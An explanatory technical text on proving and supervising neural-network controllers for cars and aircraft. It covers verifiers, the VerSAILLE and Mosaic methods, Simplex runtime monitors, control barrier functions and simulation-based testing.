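Engineers can switch a shield off only where they have a proof about the trained network itself. A neural-network verifier is a program that searches for such a proof. Engineers give it the network, a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. It then proves that no input in the set leads to a forbidden output, finds one that does, or sometimes runs out of time without an answer.

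### Splitting a network into cases

Verifiers work best on networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU is the function max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The rest of the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds. Once we know whether each ReLU is on (positive input) or off, the network is a linear function, and standard algorithms can check its properties.

Take a tiny network for the braking car with a single ReLU. It computes

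s = d − 3 − v − 2·max(0, v − 10)

and accelerates if s is positive. Does it ever accelerate with 7 metres or less to go, at a speed between 5 and 20 m/s? Up to 10 m/s the ReLU is off, so s = d − 3 − v, which is at most −1. Above 10 m/s it is on, so s = d + 17 − 3v, which stays below −6. The answer is no.

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Verifiers avoid most of them by first calculating limits on the input of each ReLU. If the question above had covered only speeds over 10 m/s, the ReLU would always have been on, so there would have been nothing to split. The best current tools calculate limits for the whole network, split a case in two only if the limits are too loose to settle the question, then repeat this for each half.

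Guy Katz and colleagues presented an early verifier of this kind, Reluplex, in 2017. They tried it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that output how an aircraft should turn to avoid another one. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs describing the two aircraft's positions and movements. Checking the original ten properties takes 186 queries. Some took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools now answer all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47.

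### How large a network can be

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems in that year's round of the annual competition. The 2026 round had 13 tools and 30 sets. Most of the sets date from earlier years, so network sizes have changed little.

The largest network is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 queries about it in 2026, but each query covers only one picture and certain changes to its pixels, a tiny fraction of the network's possible inputs. The networks are far smaller when queries cover every state of a control system. In one such set, the networks have two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and three tools solved all 12 queries.

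A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In one set of queries, the organisers deliberately included hard ones about image classifiers much smaller than the largest one, and the best tool solved 38 of 60. In another set, about networks that recognise traffic signs, the best tool found harmful pixel changes in 36 of 45 queries, and no tool proved any network reliable.

Verifiers are also complicated programs with bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that another program can check. The tool in second place, Vibecheck, had no such errors. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, so AI is now reducing the work of writing both verifiers and proofs.

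### Robustness and short horizons

Many of these queries concern local robustness, which means that a network's answer stays the same for all inputs very close to a given one. This is useful for detecting manipulated pictures but has little to do with whether a car is safe. A network that always accelerates is perfectly robust but unsafe. A good controller for the braking car cannot be robust everywhere. At 20 m/s it may accelerate at 43 metres but has to brake at 42, so somewhere in between a tiny change in distance must change its decision.

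The ACAS Xu properties cover larger sets of inputs, but each concerns a single advisory. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a whole series of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them.

Reachability tools start with a set of possible states and calculate every command the network might give, then every state the system might reach by the next decision. They repeat this for each later decision. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools. In its cruise-control problem, the car ahead slows down, and the tools have to show that the car behind stays a safe distance back for 5 seconds. Both cars' starting speeds are known to within 0.2 m/s. In a vertical collision-avoidance problem, the tools check ten one-second steps, starting from a 4-foot range of heights.

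The time is short because errors accumulate. At each step, a tool has to enclose the possible states in a shape it can calculate with. This adds states the system can never reach, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. If every step made the set 5% too large, it would be 11 times too large after 50 steps and 300 million times after 400. At ten decisions a second, 400 steps are 40 seconds of driving. One of the problems, a spacecraft docking manoeuvre, lasts 40 seconds. Simulated runs looked stable, but the sets calculated by the tool CORA grew so fast that it couldn't determine whether the controller was safe.

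### From a safe envelope to a question about the network

An invariant avoids this problem because it requires checking only one step, from every state that satisfies it. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses invariants this way in a method called VerSAILLE.

The method starts with a control envelope, which describes every action a controller may take in each state. The program for the braking car is one such envelope. KeYmaera X proves that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe for all time. ModelPlex, which also supplies the checks for shields, then turns the envelope into a formula for checking whether an action is permitted in a given state.

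VerSAILLE uses a verifier to search for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's action violates this formula. If none exists, the envelope permits the network's action in every state that satisfies the invariant. The next state therefore also satisfies the invariant, as does every later one. Although the verifier examines only single decisions, its result and the proof of the envelope together guarantee safety for a drive of any length. To make the argument exact, Teuber and colleagues represent the network as an equivalent hybrid program, so the final result is a theorem of differential dynamic logic.

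For the braking car, the query is whether there are a distance d and a speed v ≥ 0 for which all of these hold:

```
v² ≤ 2Bd                                the car can still stop
network(d, v) = accelerate              the network accelerates
d < vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)         the distance is below the threshold
```

With the usual values, the first and last lines leave a narrow strip of states. At 20 m/s it covers distances from 40 to 42.8 metres, and at 30 m/s from 90 to 94.2 metres. Below the strip the car can no longer stop in time, whatever the network does, and above it accelerating is safe. If speeds go up to 30 m/s and distances up to 200 metres, the strip contains about 1% of all states, so tests that pick states at random would mostly miss it.

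The tiny network above accelerates at any distance greater than 3 + v + 2·max(0, v − 10). Its limit compares with the distance it needs as follows:

| Speed | Network accelerates beyond | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 3 m | 0.01 m |
| 10 m/s | 13 m | 11.4 m |
| 20 m/s | 43 m | 42.8 m |
| 25 m/s | 58 m | 66.0 m |

The network's limit is one straight line between 0 and 10 m/s and another between 10 and 20 m/s. In each range, the distance needed curves below the straight line joining its end points. Since the network's limit is higher than the distance needed at both ends of each range, it is higher everywhere in between, and the network is safe at speeds up to 20 m/s.

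At 25 m/s the network is not safe. With 64 metres left, the car could still stop within 62.5 metres, but the network accelerates. A tenth of a second later, the car has 61.5 metres left and needs 63.5 to stop. The guarantee therefore holds only if something else, such as a speed limiter, keeps the car at or below 20 m/s. With VerSAILLE, engineers can restrict a proof to a range of values in this way, such as the range on which they trained the network.

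### Conditions that are not linear

The query contains v², but most verifiers in 2024 accepted only linear conditions. They also had trouble with formulas that combine many conditions with "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a companion method, Mosaic, which breaks such a query into many simple ones.

Mosaic encloses each curve between straight lines. This may make safe states look dangerous, but never the reverse. Suppose it replaced v² with a single line from 0 to 20 m/s. At 10 m/s the line gives 200 instead of 100, so the distance needed appears to be 21.4 metres instead of 11.4. The tiny network accelerates with 15 metres available, so the verifier would report a counterexample even though the action is harmless.

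Mosaic then checks the counterexample against the exact formula. Every counterexample lies in a region where each ReLU stays on or stays off, so the network is linear there. An exact solver therefore needs variables only for the inputs, here d and v, not for each neuron. If the region contains no real violation, Mosaic discards it and continues. The method is complete for ReLU networks, which means that with enough time it always ends with a proof or a real counterexample. It can also list every region that contains a real counterexample.

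Mosaic is named for the way it divides the inputs into regions that fit together like tiles. It collects all forbidden outputs for a region into one query, so the verifier never has to analyse the same region twice. In the aircraft study described next, simply rewriting the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced 19,000.

Other verifiers are starting to handle nonlinear problems too. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's file format has allowed nonlinear operations since 2026, and α,β-CROWN answered all 50 queries in a new nonlinear cruise-control set.

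### Collision avoidance in the vertical

Teuber and colleagues applied both methods to networks that tell a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. A near mid-air collision means the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A separate network with 270 ReLUs handles each previous piece of advice. The envelope and its invariant came from an earlier collision-avoidance proof by Jeannin and colleagues.

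The study assumed that the other aircraft flies level. It covered height differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second and the period from 40 to 6 seconds before the aircraft meet.

| Previous advice | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | 0 |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | 0 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
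| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

All eight scenarios together took about 28 hours on a laptop processor. Finding the first counterexample took between 2 minutes and 1.4 hours, and the rest of the time went into listing the others. The number of regions does not measure risk, because some are much larger or much more likely to occur than others.

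In one counterexample, the pilot is climbing as advised when the network switches its advice to a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. Six seconds later the aircraft nearly collide, which better advice would have prevented.

The two proofs cover every piece of advice except "clear of conflict", which the study left out. They also assume that the other aircraft flies level. When the researchers dropped that assumption, they found counterexamples in these two scenarios as well. The proof for "do not climb" succeeded only because Mosaic's exact check eliminated false alarms that approximation alone would have left.

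They found a similar problem in a controller they had trained to steer an airship in changing wind. It performed very well on average, but the verifier showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space. Ordinary tests had missed the danger because the gusts that caused it were so unlikely.

### A neural car that failed its proof

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) applied VerSAILLE to a car in a single motorway lane. Their envelope allows for another car that may brake or accelerate at any moment, and for reaction times and braking forces that vary within limits. KeYmaera X proved the envelope safe, but both networks they trained to drive within it failed.

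Before training their own networks, the researchers found that they couldn't use the ones supplied with the case study. The "brake" command in those networks didn't always mean braking, so a proof about braking wouldn't apply to it. The networks changed a target speed in steps of 5 m/s. If a car was driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" would lower the target to 15 m/s, and the car would still speed up.

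One trained network chooses directly between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. In 3.6 hours the verifier found 14,917 regions with counterexamples. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop. Braking would have prevented all 538 crashes in ordinary traffic. The simulated cars in the training traffic rarely braked hard, so the network had little opportunity to learn how to respond when a car did.

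In a second attempt, the researchers used a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, and made emergency stops common during training. They also assumed that the car always brakes at full force. This network drove 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash. The verifier still found 11,059 regions with counterexamples in 1.9 hours. Simulations started from these regions led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car.

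These results are consistent with each other. By the calculation used for failure-free driving, 1,000 clean runs rule out only a crash rate above about 0.3%, and only for starting positions like those in the test. The verifier searched every position the specification allows, including ones the test rarely or never picked.

In 221 of the simulations, the car crashed even when it braked fully, which the proof rules out. The error came from the simulator, which calculates movement in short time steps. With shorter steps, the car no longer crashed under full braking, but in almost all of these cases it still crashed when the network was driving.

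### Proof or shield

A shield and VerSAILLE can use the same formula. The shield evaluates it for the current state before each action, while the verifier checks it for all states before the car drives. The shield is therefore much easier to apply. It works with a network of any size, even one that isn't safe by itself. Prebet and colleagues' first network crashed in 99.6% of runs when they tested it behind a braking car. With a shield, the network never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5.

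A verified network doesn't need a shield to check its actions while it is running. This matters most when there is no safe action to substitute, or when the network chooses from a continuous range of actions and a good replacement is hard to find. Verification also reveals faults that a shield would hide, so engineers can retrain the network on the counterexamples and verify it again.

So far a shield is usually the more practical choice, because most of the networks in these studies failed their proofs. Neither method helps if the model is wrong, so both still need a model monitor.

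### Why the inputs have to be few

The query for the braking car is possible because the network's inputs, distance and speed, are also variables in the model. A camera network receives pixels, and nobody can write such a query about pixels. Fulton and colleagues describe the same gap in verification tools. Provers for physical systems typically handle 10 to 15 equations about positions and speeds, while verifiers for image networks can handle many inputs but do not model how the scene changes over time.

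Engineers can still account for a camera's errors by adding its contract to the query. They add the measured distance d̂ as another variable, require d̂ ≤ d + 2, and give the network d̂ instead of d. The tiny network then fails even at 20 m/s. If the obstacle is 42 metres away and the camera reports 44, the network accelerates, although accelerating safely requires 42.8 metres.

Every additional input also makes the calculation harder. For a query with M conditions and a network with N ReLUs and I inputs, the worst-case running time of Mosaic grows as

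2^(M + N + 2^I).

The term 2^I is 4 for two inputs, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. Real queries usually take far less time than this, but by 2024 the largest network that Teuber and colleagues had verified had 270 ReLUs. Other tools can handle the classifier with 138 million parameters only because each query covers just the inputs close to a single picture.

One way to reduce the number of inputs is to have a second network generate the controller's input pictures from a few numbers. A set of problems in the competition does this for an aircraft on a taxiway. The combined network has four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variations in its surroundings. Several tools answered all 60 queries about it. The answers apply to the pictures the generator can produce, which may not include what a real camera records on a wet taxiway at dusk.

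## Supervising a learned controller while it runs

Engineers can still use a controller that fails verification or is too complex to verify, if a verified controller can take over from it. The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It consists of a capable but unverified controller, a simple, verified fallback controller, a runtime monitor and a switch. According to Crenshaw (2008), the system keeps the safety of the fallback controller and gains the features of the unverified one.

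*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with a sorting example, in which engineers have verified a slow program but not a faster, more complicated one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, change or delete any. A single pass through the result shows whether it is in order. If the fast program is late or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

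A car has no such test for whether a command is the right one. The monitor therefore checks whether the fallback controller could still keep the car safe after the command, which is easier to determine. If the fallback controller might not be able to, the monitor rejects the command. Otherwise it lets the command through, even if it is a poor one. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller of its own and a simpler one derived from the 747, whose control laws had been in use for over 25 years. The newer controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older one can handle.

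The unverified controller can also be a person. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a student pilot who passed out in 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

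### What engineers have to prove

The fallback controller must keep the system safe starting from any state in which the monitor can switch to it. For the braking car, these are the states that satisfy its invariant, so the monitor has to switch while the car still has room to stop.

When the region of recoverable states has no simple formula, engineers can look for a barrier certificate that separates it from the dangerous states, as Yang, Islam and colleagues do. Engineers can also have the monitor simulate the fallback before it approves each command. For the braking car, the monitor would predict where the command leads, simulate up to four seconds of braking from there and reject the command if the simulated car hits the obstacle. Simulation handles slopes and bends more easily than a formula, but small errors in the model grow over a long simulation. It also allows for a fallback that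 sometimes fails to find a new safe plan, since the vehicle can then follow the last plan that passed the check.

The monitor also has to react in time. Suppose it takes 0.3 seconds to detect that the car must stop. At a steady 20 m/s, the car covers 6 metres in that time, so a car that should have started braking 40 metres from the obstacle starts at 34 metres and hits it at 7.7 m/s.

The delay adds more to the required distance if the unverified controller accelerates during it. The distance formula must then cover 0.4 seconds, which is the delay plus the usual 0.1 seconds between decisions. The three terms become 8, 0.16 and 43.26 metres, which total 51.4 metres instead of 42.8. If the car only has 42.8 metres, it has to slow to about 18 m/s before it may accelerate.

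Such delays are hard to bound for neural networks, because the software and hardware that run them are designed for good average speed and occasionally take much longer. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) therefore run the network on one part of a chip, under Linux, and the monitor and fallback on another, under an operating system with predictable timing. A small program underneath keeps the two parts separate. If the network's output is late, the fallback takes over. The separation also protects the fallback from faults and cyberattacks on the network's side, and Sha lists this protection among the properties to prove. Nesti and colleagues tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a small rover, and found that it prevented failures caused by the networks.

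### Switching back

The fallback is usually safe but performs poorly otherwise, so engineers want the learned controller back in charge soon. The simplest rule returns control as soon as the monitor's condition holds again. For the braking car with the 0.3-second delay, the fallback takes over at 51.4 metres. A tenth of a second later the car is moving at 19.5 m/s, has 49.4 metres left and needs 49.2, so the learned controller takes over again. If it accelerates, the fallback has to take over again almost at once.

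Engineers can prevent this by making the condition for switching back stricter than the condition for taking over. *SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for robots, does this with two sets of states, "safe" and "safer". Suppose the braking car's fallback returns control only when the stopping distance is at most 60% of the distance left. The figure is 78% when the fallback takes over, so it brakes for 1.4 seconds, slowing the car to 13 m/s, before it hands back control. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is on a course that avoids the ground, and some systems wait for a person to reset them.

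For some machines, frequent switching is dangerous in itself. Two controllers may each be stable but make the system unstable when they alternate, because each can amplify a disturbance briefly before damping it. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) prevents this with a minimum time τ between switches,

τ > log κ / log(1/ρ).

Here κ is the largest initial amplification and ρ is the factor by which a disturbance shrinks with each later step. If κ is 3 and ρ is 0.9, each controller has to stay in charge for at least 11 steps, or just over a second at ten decisions per second. But in a Simplex system, a minimum time is safe only for the fallback, because the monitor must be free to interrupt the learned controller at any moment. Also, nobody knows κ or ρ for an unverified network.

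### Gentler interventions

A monitor with only one fallback has to reject every command from which that fallback could not recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) uses several fallbacks. The monitor accepts a command if at least one of them could recover afterwards, and keeps that one ready. The braking car could have a second fallback that steers. Moving 2 metres to the side at a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² takes one second. At 20 m/s, the car travels 20 metres in that time, whereas stopping takes 40 metres. The monitor could then intervene much later, provided the next lane is clear and the tyres can grip.

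A control barrier function avoids the abrupt switch by adjusting the learned controller's action. Engineers choose a function h of the system's state x that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. If the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u when the controller takes action u, the filter permits only actions that satisfy

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first of the two main terms is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero at zero and increases with h, so h may fall quickly while the system is far from danger but must stop falling when it reaches zero. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the learned controller's output.

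For the braking car, h can be the distance left minus the stopping distance, d − v²/(2B). With α(h) = γh, the inequality becomes a limit on the acceleration a:

a ≤ B(γh/v − 1).

If γ is 1 per second and the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the filter permits the full acceleration of 2 m/s² at 68 metres from the obstacle. At 60 metres it permits no acceleration, at 50 it requires braking at 2.5 m/s², and at 40 it requires full braking. A Simplex monitor without the detection delay would not intervene until 42.8 metres, and would then brake as hard as possible. A larger γ makes the filter act later and more sharply.

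Full braking always satisfies the inequality while h is zero or more, so the filter always has a permitted action in this model. Finding h is the hard part, and it takes the same work as finding an invariant. The inequality assumes continuous control, so a computer that updates its action ten times a second needs an extra margin.

### Guarding against missed obstacles

All these monitors need the obstacle's position. If they get it from the same network as the planner, they miss whatever that network misses. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examined four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the system failed to detect a lorry or a crash barrier, and in the fourth it ignored a pedestrian because it kept changing its classification of her.

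Perception Simplex adds a second obstacle detector that uses geometry instead of learning. It takes data from a lidar (a laser scanner) and separates the ground from anything that rises steeply out of it. It doesn't classify what it finds, because the car has to avoid an obstacle whatever it is. If it finds something in the car's way that the learned detector has missed, the car brakes.

The simple method makes it possible to prove which obstacles the detector will find. At a distance x, it finds every obstacle whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and the settings. This gives a distance D within which the car can rely on detection. If the whole system takes at most L seconds to respond and the car brakes at a, it must satisfy vL + v²/(2a) ≤ D, so its highest safe speed is

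v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

In the simulation, with braking at 7.5 m/s² and a response time of 0.01 seconds, the limit was 17.71 m/s. This corresponds to a D of about 21 metres, well short of the lidar's 100-metre range, because the detector is guaranteed to detect an object as low as the back of a car only at short range. A response time of 0.3 seconds would lower the limit to 15.7 m/s.

The researchers ran 2,400 simulations with a stationary vehicle ahead. In a third of them, they deleted the vehicle from the network's output. At starting speeds below the limit, these runs turned out as well as runs in which the car braked from the start. Above the limit, they ended in more collisions.

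They also checked the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's recordings, with 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison matched all but 163 of these to detections. The researchers inspected the 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels. They counted the other ten as found because the detector had detected the vehicle but split it into several pieces. This result is encouraging, but 16 clear-weather scenes contain few unusual obstacles.

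The guarantee covers obstacles that stand still or move away from the car. It doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road, and the only response is a full stop.

### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

Perception Simplex also stops for obstacles that aren't in the way, because its geometric detector has no information about lanes. A network could supply this information, but safety standards normally forbid a monitor from relying on unverified outputs. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) determines when an exception is acceptable.

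They draw the driving software as a graph, with an arrow from each module to every module that depends on it. The monitor may use a learned output only if no path of arrows runs between its module and the obstacle detector in either direction. For example, if a learned module cleaned up the lidar data for both the detector and the monitor, one fault could hide the same obstacle from both. Using the output of a later module, such as the planner, would create a loop, which the analysis doesn't cover.

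Lane detection meets this condition in the driving model they used. The monitor brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignores anything further away. The guarantee also requires correct lane boundaries, working sensors and stationary obstacles.

In one experiment, the network missed an obstacle close to the car's lane but not in it. The car completed its route in one of ten runs with Perception Simplex and in seven of ten with the new version, with no collisions in either case. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, an unsupervised car hit it every time, while both versions always stopped. These results suggest an improvement, but ten runs are too few to measure it well.

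The monitor can also send information about the missed obstacle to the planner, so that the planner can find a way around it before the fallback has to brake. In a separate simulator, whose planner accepts such information, the car completed 29 of 39 runs. The researchers have not yet tested both directions of communication in one system.

The Synergistic Simplex paper argues that relying on lane detection adds no new assumption, because a car that misjudges its lane is already in danger. This is only partly convincing, since a lane error can now also stop the monitor from braking. Suppose that a lane error alone causes a crash 20% of the time, that a missed obstacle causes one 90% of the time if the monitor doesn't brake, and that a lane error stops the monitor from braking half the time. If both errors occur, the chance of a crash is 20% with Perception Simplex, 56% with Synergistic Simplex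 and 92% with no monitor.

Such double errors may not be rare, because lane and obstacle detection use the same sensor data and, in this experiment, belong to one trained model. The rule about arrows excludes modules that depend on each other but permits modules that share a common cause of failure.

### Replacing the learned controller

Companies update learned controllers often, and would like to do so without repeating the safety argument. Hobbs and colleagues list this among the main benefits of runtime supervision, because the proof concerns the monitor and the fallback. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, set out conditions under which it works. In their analysis, a learned controller proposes actions, and a gate either lets a proposal through or hands control to the fallback. The conditions are:

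- Before each decision, the gate works out a set of permitted actions, and the probability that this set contains any unsafe action is below a known limit.
- No other proposal can reach the brakes, engine or steering, and the learned controller cannot loosen the check. A rule that skips the check when the network reports high confidence would violate this condition.
- A proof at design time shows that the system stays safe if every action it carries out is safe or comes from the fallback. Any remaining risk in this proof has a known limit.

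Under these conditions, the same bound on the probability of a violation holds for every learned controller, even one trained to cause an accident or one that engineers swap in during a drive.

Testing each proposed action separately doesn't meet the condition on the set. Suppose a statistical test wrongly accepts an unsafe action 5% of the time. If the controller can try ten unsafe actions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 tries it is about 92%. Many planners try again after a rejection, so this can happen even if the controller isn't malicious.

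The bound on the probability of a violation during a drive is

Γ + Σε + η,

where Γ is the chance that the true state is ever outside the range the gate considers possible, Σε adds up the chances that the gate makes a mistake within that range, and η is the remaining risk from the design-time proof. If the gate uses a fixed calculation that is certain to be right, ε is zero. The braking car can do this by subtracting its error allowance from the measured distance and evaluating the formula. All the statistical risk then lies in the measurements.

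This also limits what engineers may replace. A new perception network changes the measurements, so engineers have to establish Γ again. A new planner can affect Γ too, because conformal limits calculated from drives with one controller don't automatically hold for others, as Wan and colleagues point out. Engineers can therefore replace the planner without a new safety argument only if their limit on measurement errors holds however the car drives.

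The remaining risk η must also cover every controller, including one that triggers the fallback constantly. If each emergency stop has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a rear-end collision, a hundred stops in one drive add a risk of about 1 in 1,000. If the fallback itself is safe, a poor controller affects only performance.

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that no gate can avoid. Suppose an empty road and a road with a dark obstacle look similar to the car's sensors, and accelerating is safe only on the empty road. Let p be the chance that the gate permits an unsafe action when the obstacle is there, and β the chance that it forbids acceleration when the road is empty. Then

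p + β + δ ≥ 1,

where δ measures how different the sensor data are in the two situations, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (never alike). If δ is 0.9 and engineers want p to be 10⁻⁸, the gate must forbid acceleration on at least about 10% of empty roads. A cleverer gate cannot improve this, but a better sensor can, by increasing δ. Otherwise the car has to do something that is safe in both situations, such as driving slowly, or engineers have to keep it away from places where the two can be confused.

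### How supervision fails

When the monitor and the learned controller share a sensor, one fault can mislead both. The typical sign is a collision with no alarm before it in the log. Engineers can look for the problem earlier by feeding false data into one sensor at a time and checking whether the monitor reacts. Simple checks for missing signals or impossible values will find a dead sensor, but not one that reports a wrong but plausible distance. A monitor that acts on bad data can also cause harm. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) doesn't activate if a system it depends on has failed, because with faulty navigation data it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

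Some systems have no safe state to fall back to. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its fallback may be to circle over a clear area, and a spacecraft may move to a safe orbit. A car can stop, but not safely on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. A fallback that stops the car there can work as designed and still lead to a collision from behind or a blocked junction. Fallbacks for different dangers can also conflict. An aircraft that climbs to avoid the ground may enter forbidden airspace, so engineers have to decide in advance which limit matters more.

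Constant switching shows up in the log as many short interventions close together. Passengers feel it as jerking, and it wears out brakes and motors. If it persists after engineers tighten the condition for switching back, the learned controller is probably heading for the same limit each time it regains control.

Thresholds tuned for comfort are harder to judge, because people switch off a system that annoys them. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. The developers therefore had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they felt they had to, and decided from the results that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

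Adjusting the later limit for comfort as well is dangerous. Suppose passengers complain about the braking car, and somebody lowers its threshold at 20 m/s from 51.4 metres to 45. There are fewer interventions, but in the worst case the car now hits the obstacle at 8 m/s. Engineers can detect this problem by recording how much distance is left after each emergency stop. If that distance shrinks while the number of interventions falls, and nobody has improved the learned controller, the threshold is probably too low.

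## Testing the assembled system in simulation

A car can have a verified planner, a tested perception network and a working monitor and still crash, because each proof relies on assumptions about the other parts, and some may be false. The braking car's model, for example, assumes that full deceleration begins at once. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, brakes at up to 6 m/s² but reaches that rate gradually. The formula v²/(2B) gives a stopping distance of 33 metres from 20 m/s, but Apollo needs 50, according to *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024). A proof with B = 6 would be valid, but the car would start braking almost 17 metres too late.

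Apollo's stopping distance also depends on how long it has been braking. It needs 31.7 metres to stop from 15 m/s if it has just started to brake, but 20.4 metres if it has been braking since 20 m/s. An invariant that uses only distance and speed has to use the longer stopping distance.

Sifakis and Harel consider simulation and testing the only feasible way to validate a whole autonomous system, whether engineers built it from models or from data. A proof about a whole car would need a model of every part, including neural networks that nobody can describe formally. Dangerous situations are also hard to reproduce on public roads. Bozga and Sifakis proved that modelled cars with perfect perception avoid collisions, however many cars there are. Their proof does not cover a finished car with all its software, so Sifakis and Harel's claim is still reasonable.

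### A simulator, a scenario generator and a monitor

Sifakis and Harel describe a test set-up with three programs. One is a simulator, which contains a map and a model of each vehicle. In every cycle, the simulator sends each vehicle the relevant facts about its surroundings, collects its response and calculates the new configuration, which is the state and map position of every vehicle.

The scenario generator sets where the vehicles start, where they are going and what they do on the way. It has to account for how they behave. If a scenario requires a car to accelerate towards a queue, the car's collision avoidance may prevent it, and the engineers then test something other than what they intended.

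The monitor checks each run against properties in temporal logic. Some are safety properties, such as

□ ¬(car 1 in the junction ∧ car 2 in the junction).

Other rules require the car to do something within a time limit, such as reach the far side of the junction within a minute. Engineers usually write these rules for all cars and all junctions of a certain type. The monitor first replaces "all cars" with the cars in the simulation, so with three cars, a rule about pairs of cars becomes three rules, one for each pair. It then turns the rules into a state machine that follows the run and reports any violation.

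### Realism and access to meaning

The monitor can evaluate "car 1 in the junction" only if the simulator exports that fact. Many industrial simulators run on game engines, which produce realistic pictures but were not designed to export facts about junctions and priority. Sifakis and Harel therefore see a conflict between realism and what they call semantic awareness.

A semantic model has to leave out most details, and some of those details affect the result. The rule about the junction doesn't mention rain, but a car that would stop before the junction on a dry road may stop in it on a wet one. If the simulator doesn't export the weather, the monitor can record the same starting configuration for two runs that end differently. Engineers can reduce the problem by adjusting the level of detail, with a coarse simulation for a whole journey and a fine one for an emergency stop.

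Li and colleagues' program reads the vehicles' positions and speeds from the simulator and passes them directly to the driving software. This makes the tests less realistic, since they cover decisions and control but not learned perception. It also makes the results easier to interpret, because a misread camera image cannot have caused any of the failures.

### Calculating the hardest fair test

A crash is evidence of a fault only if the car could have avoided it. A car that starts 10 metres from a wall at 20 m/s would have to brake at 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres allow, so no software could stop it in time. Li and colleagues therefore calculate the most difficult situations that a car can still handle safely, which they call critical configurations.

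They need to know how far each car travels while braking to a stop, how long it takes to cover a given distance while accelerating, and how fast it is going at the end of that distance. Suppose the braking car approaches a yield sign at 10 m/s to join a main road with a speed limit of 20 m/s, and is 10 metres from the merging point, exactly its stopping distance. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it reaches the merging point after 0.92 seconds at a speed of 11.8 m/s.

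A car arriving on the main road covers 18.3 metres in that time and needs another 40 metres to stop, so it must be at least 58.3 metres away. The merging car then needs 14 metres to stop, in case the vehicle in front is standing still. In the critical configuration, the arriving car is therefore 58.3 metres before the merging point and the front vehicle is 14 metres beyond it. If either is closer, the merging car should wait.

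Changing lanes follows the same pattern, except that the car keeps its speed. When crossing a main road, the car only has to be out of the way before the other car arrives. The formula leaves out the 40 metres for stopping, so it is less strict than Bozga and Sifakis's rule. At a traffic light, the car must enter the junction before the light turns red and leave it before the side road gets a green light.

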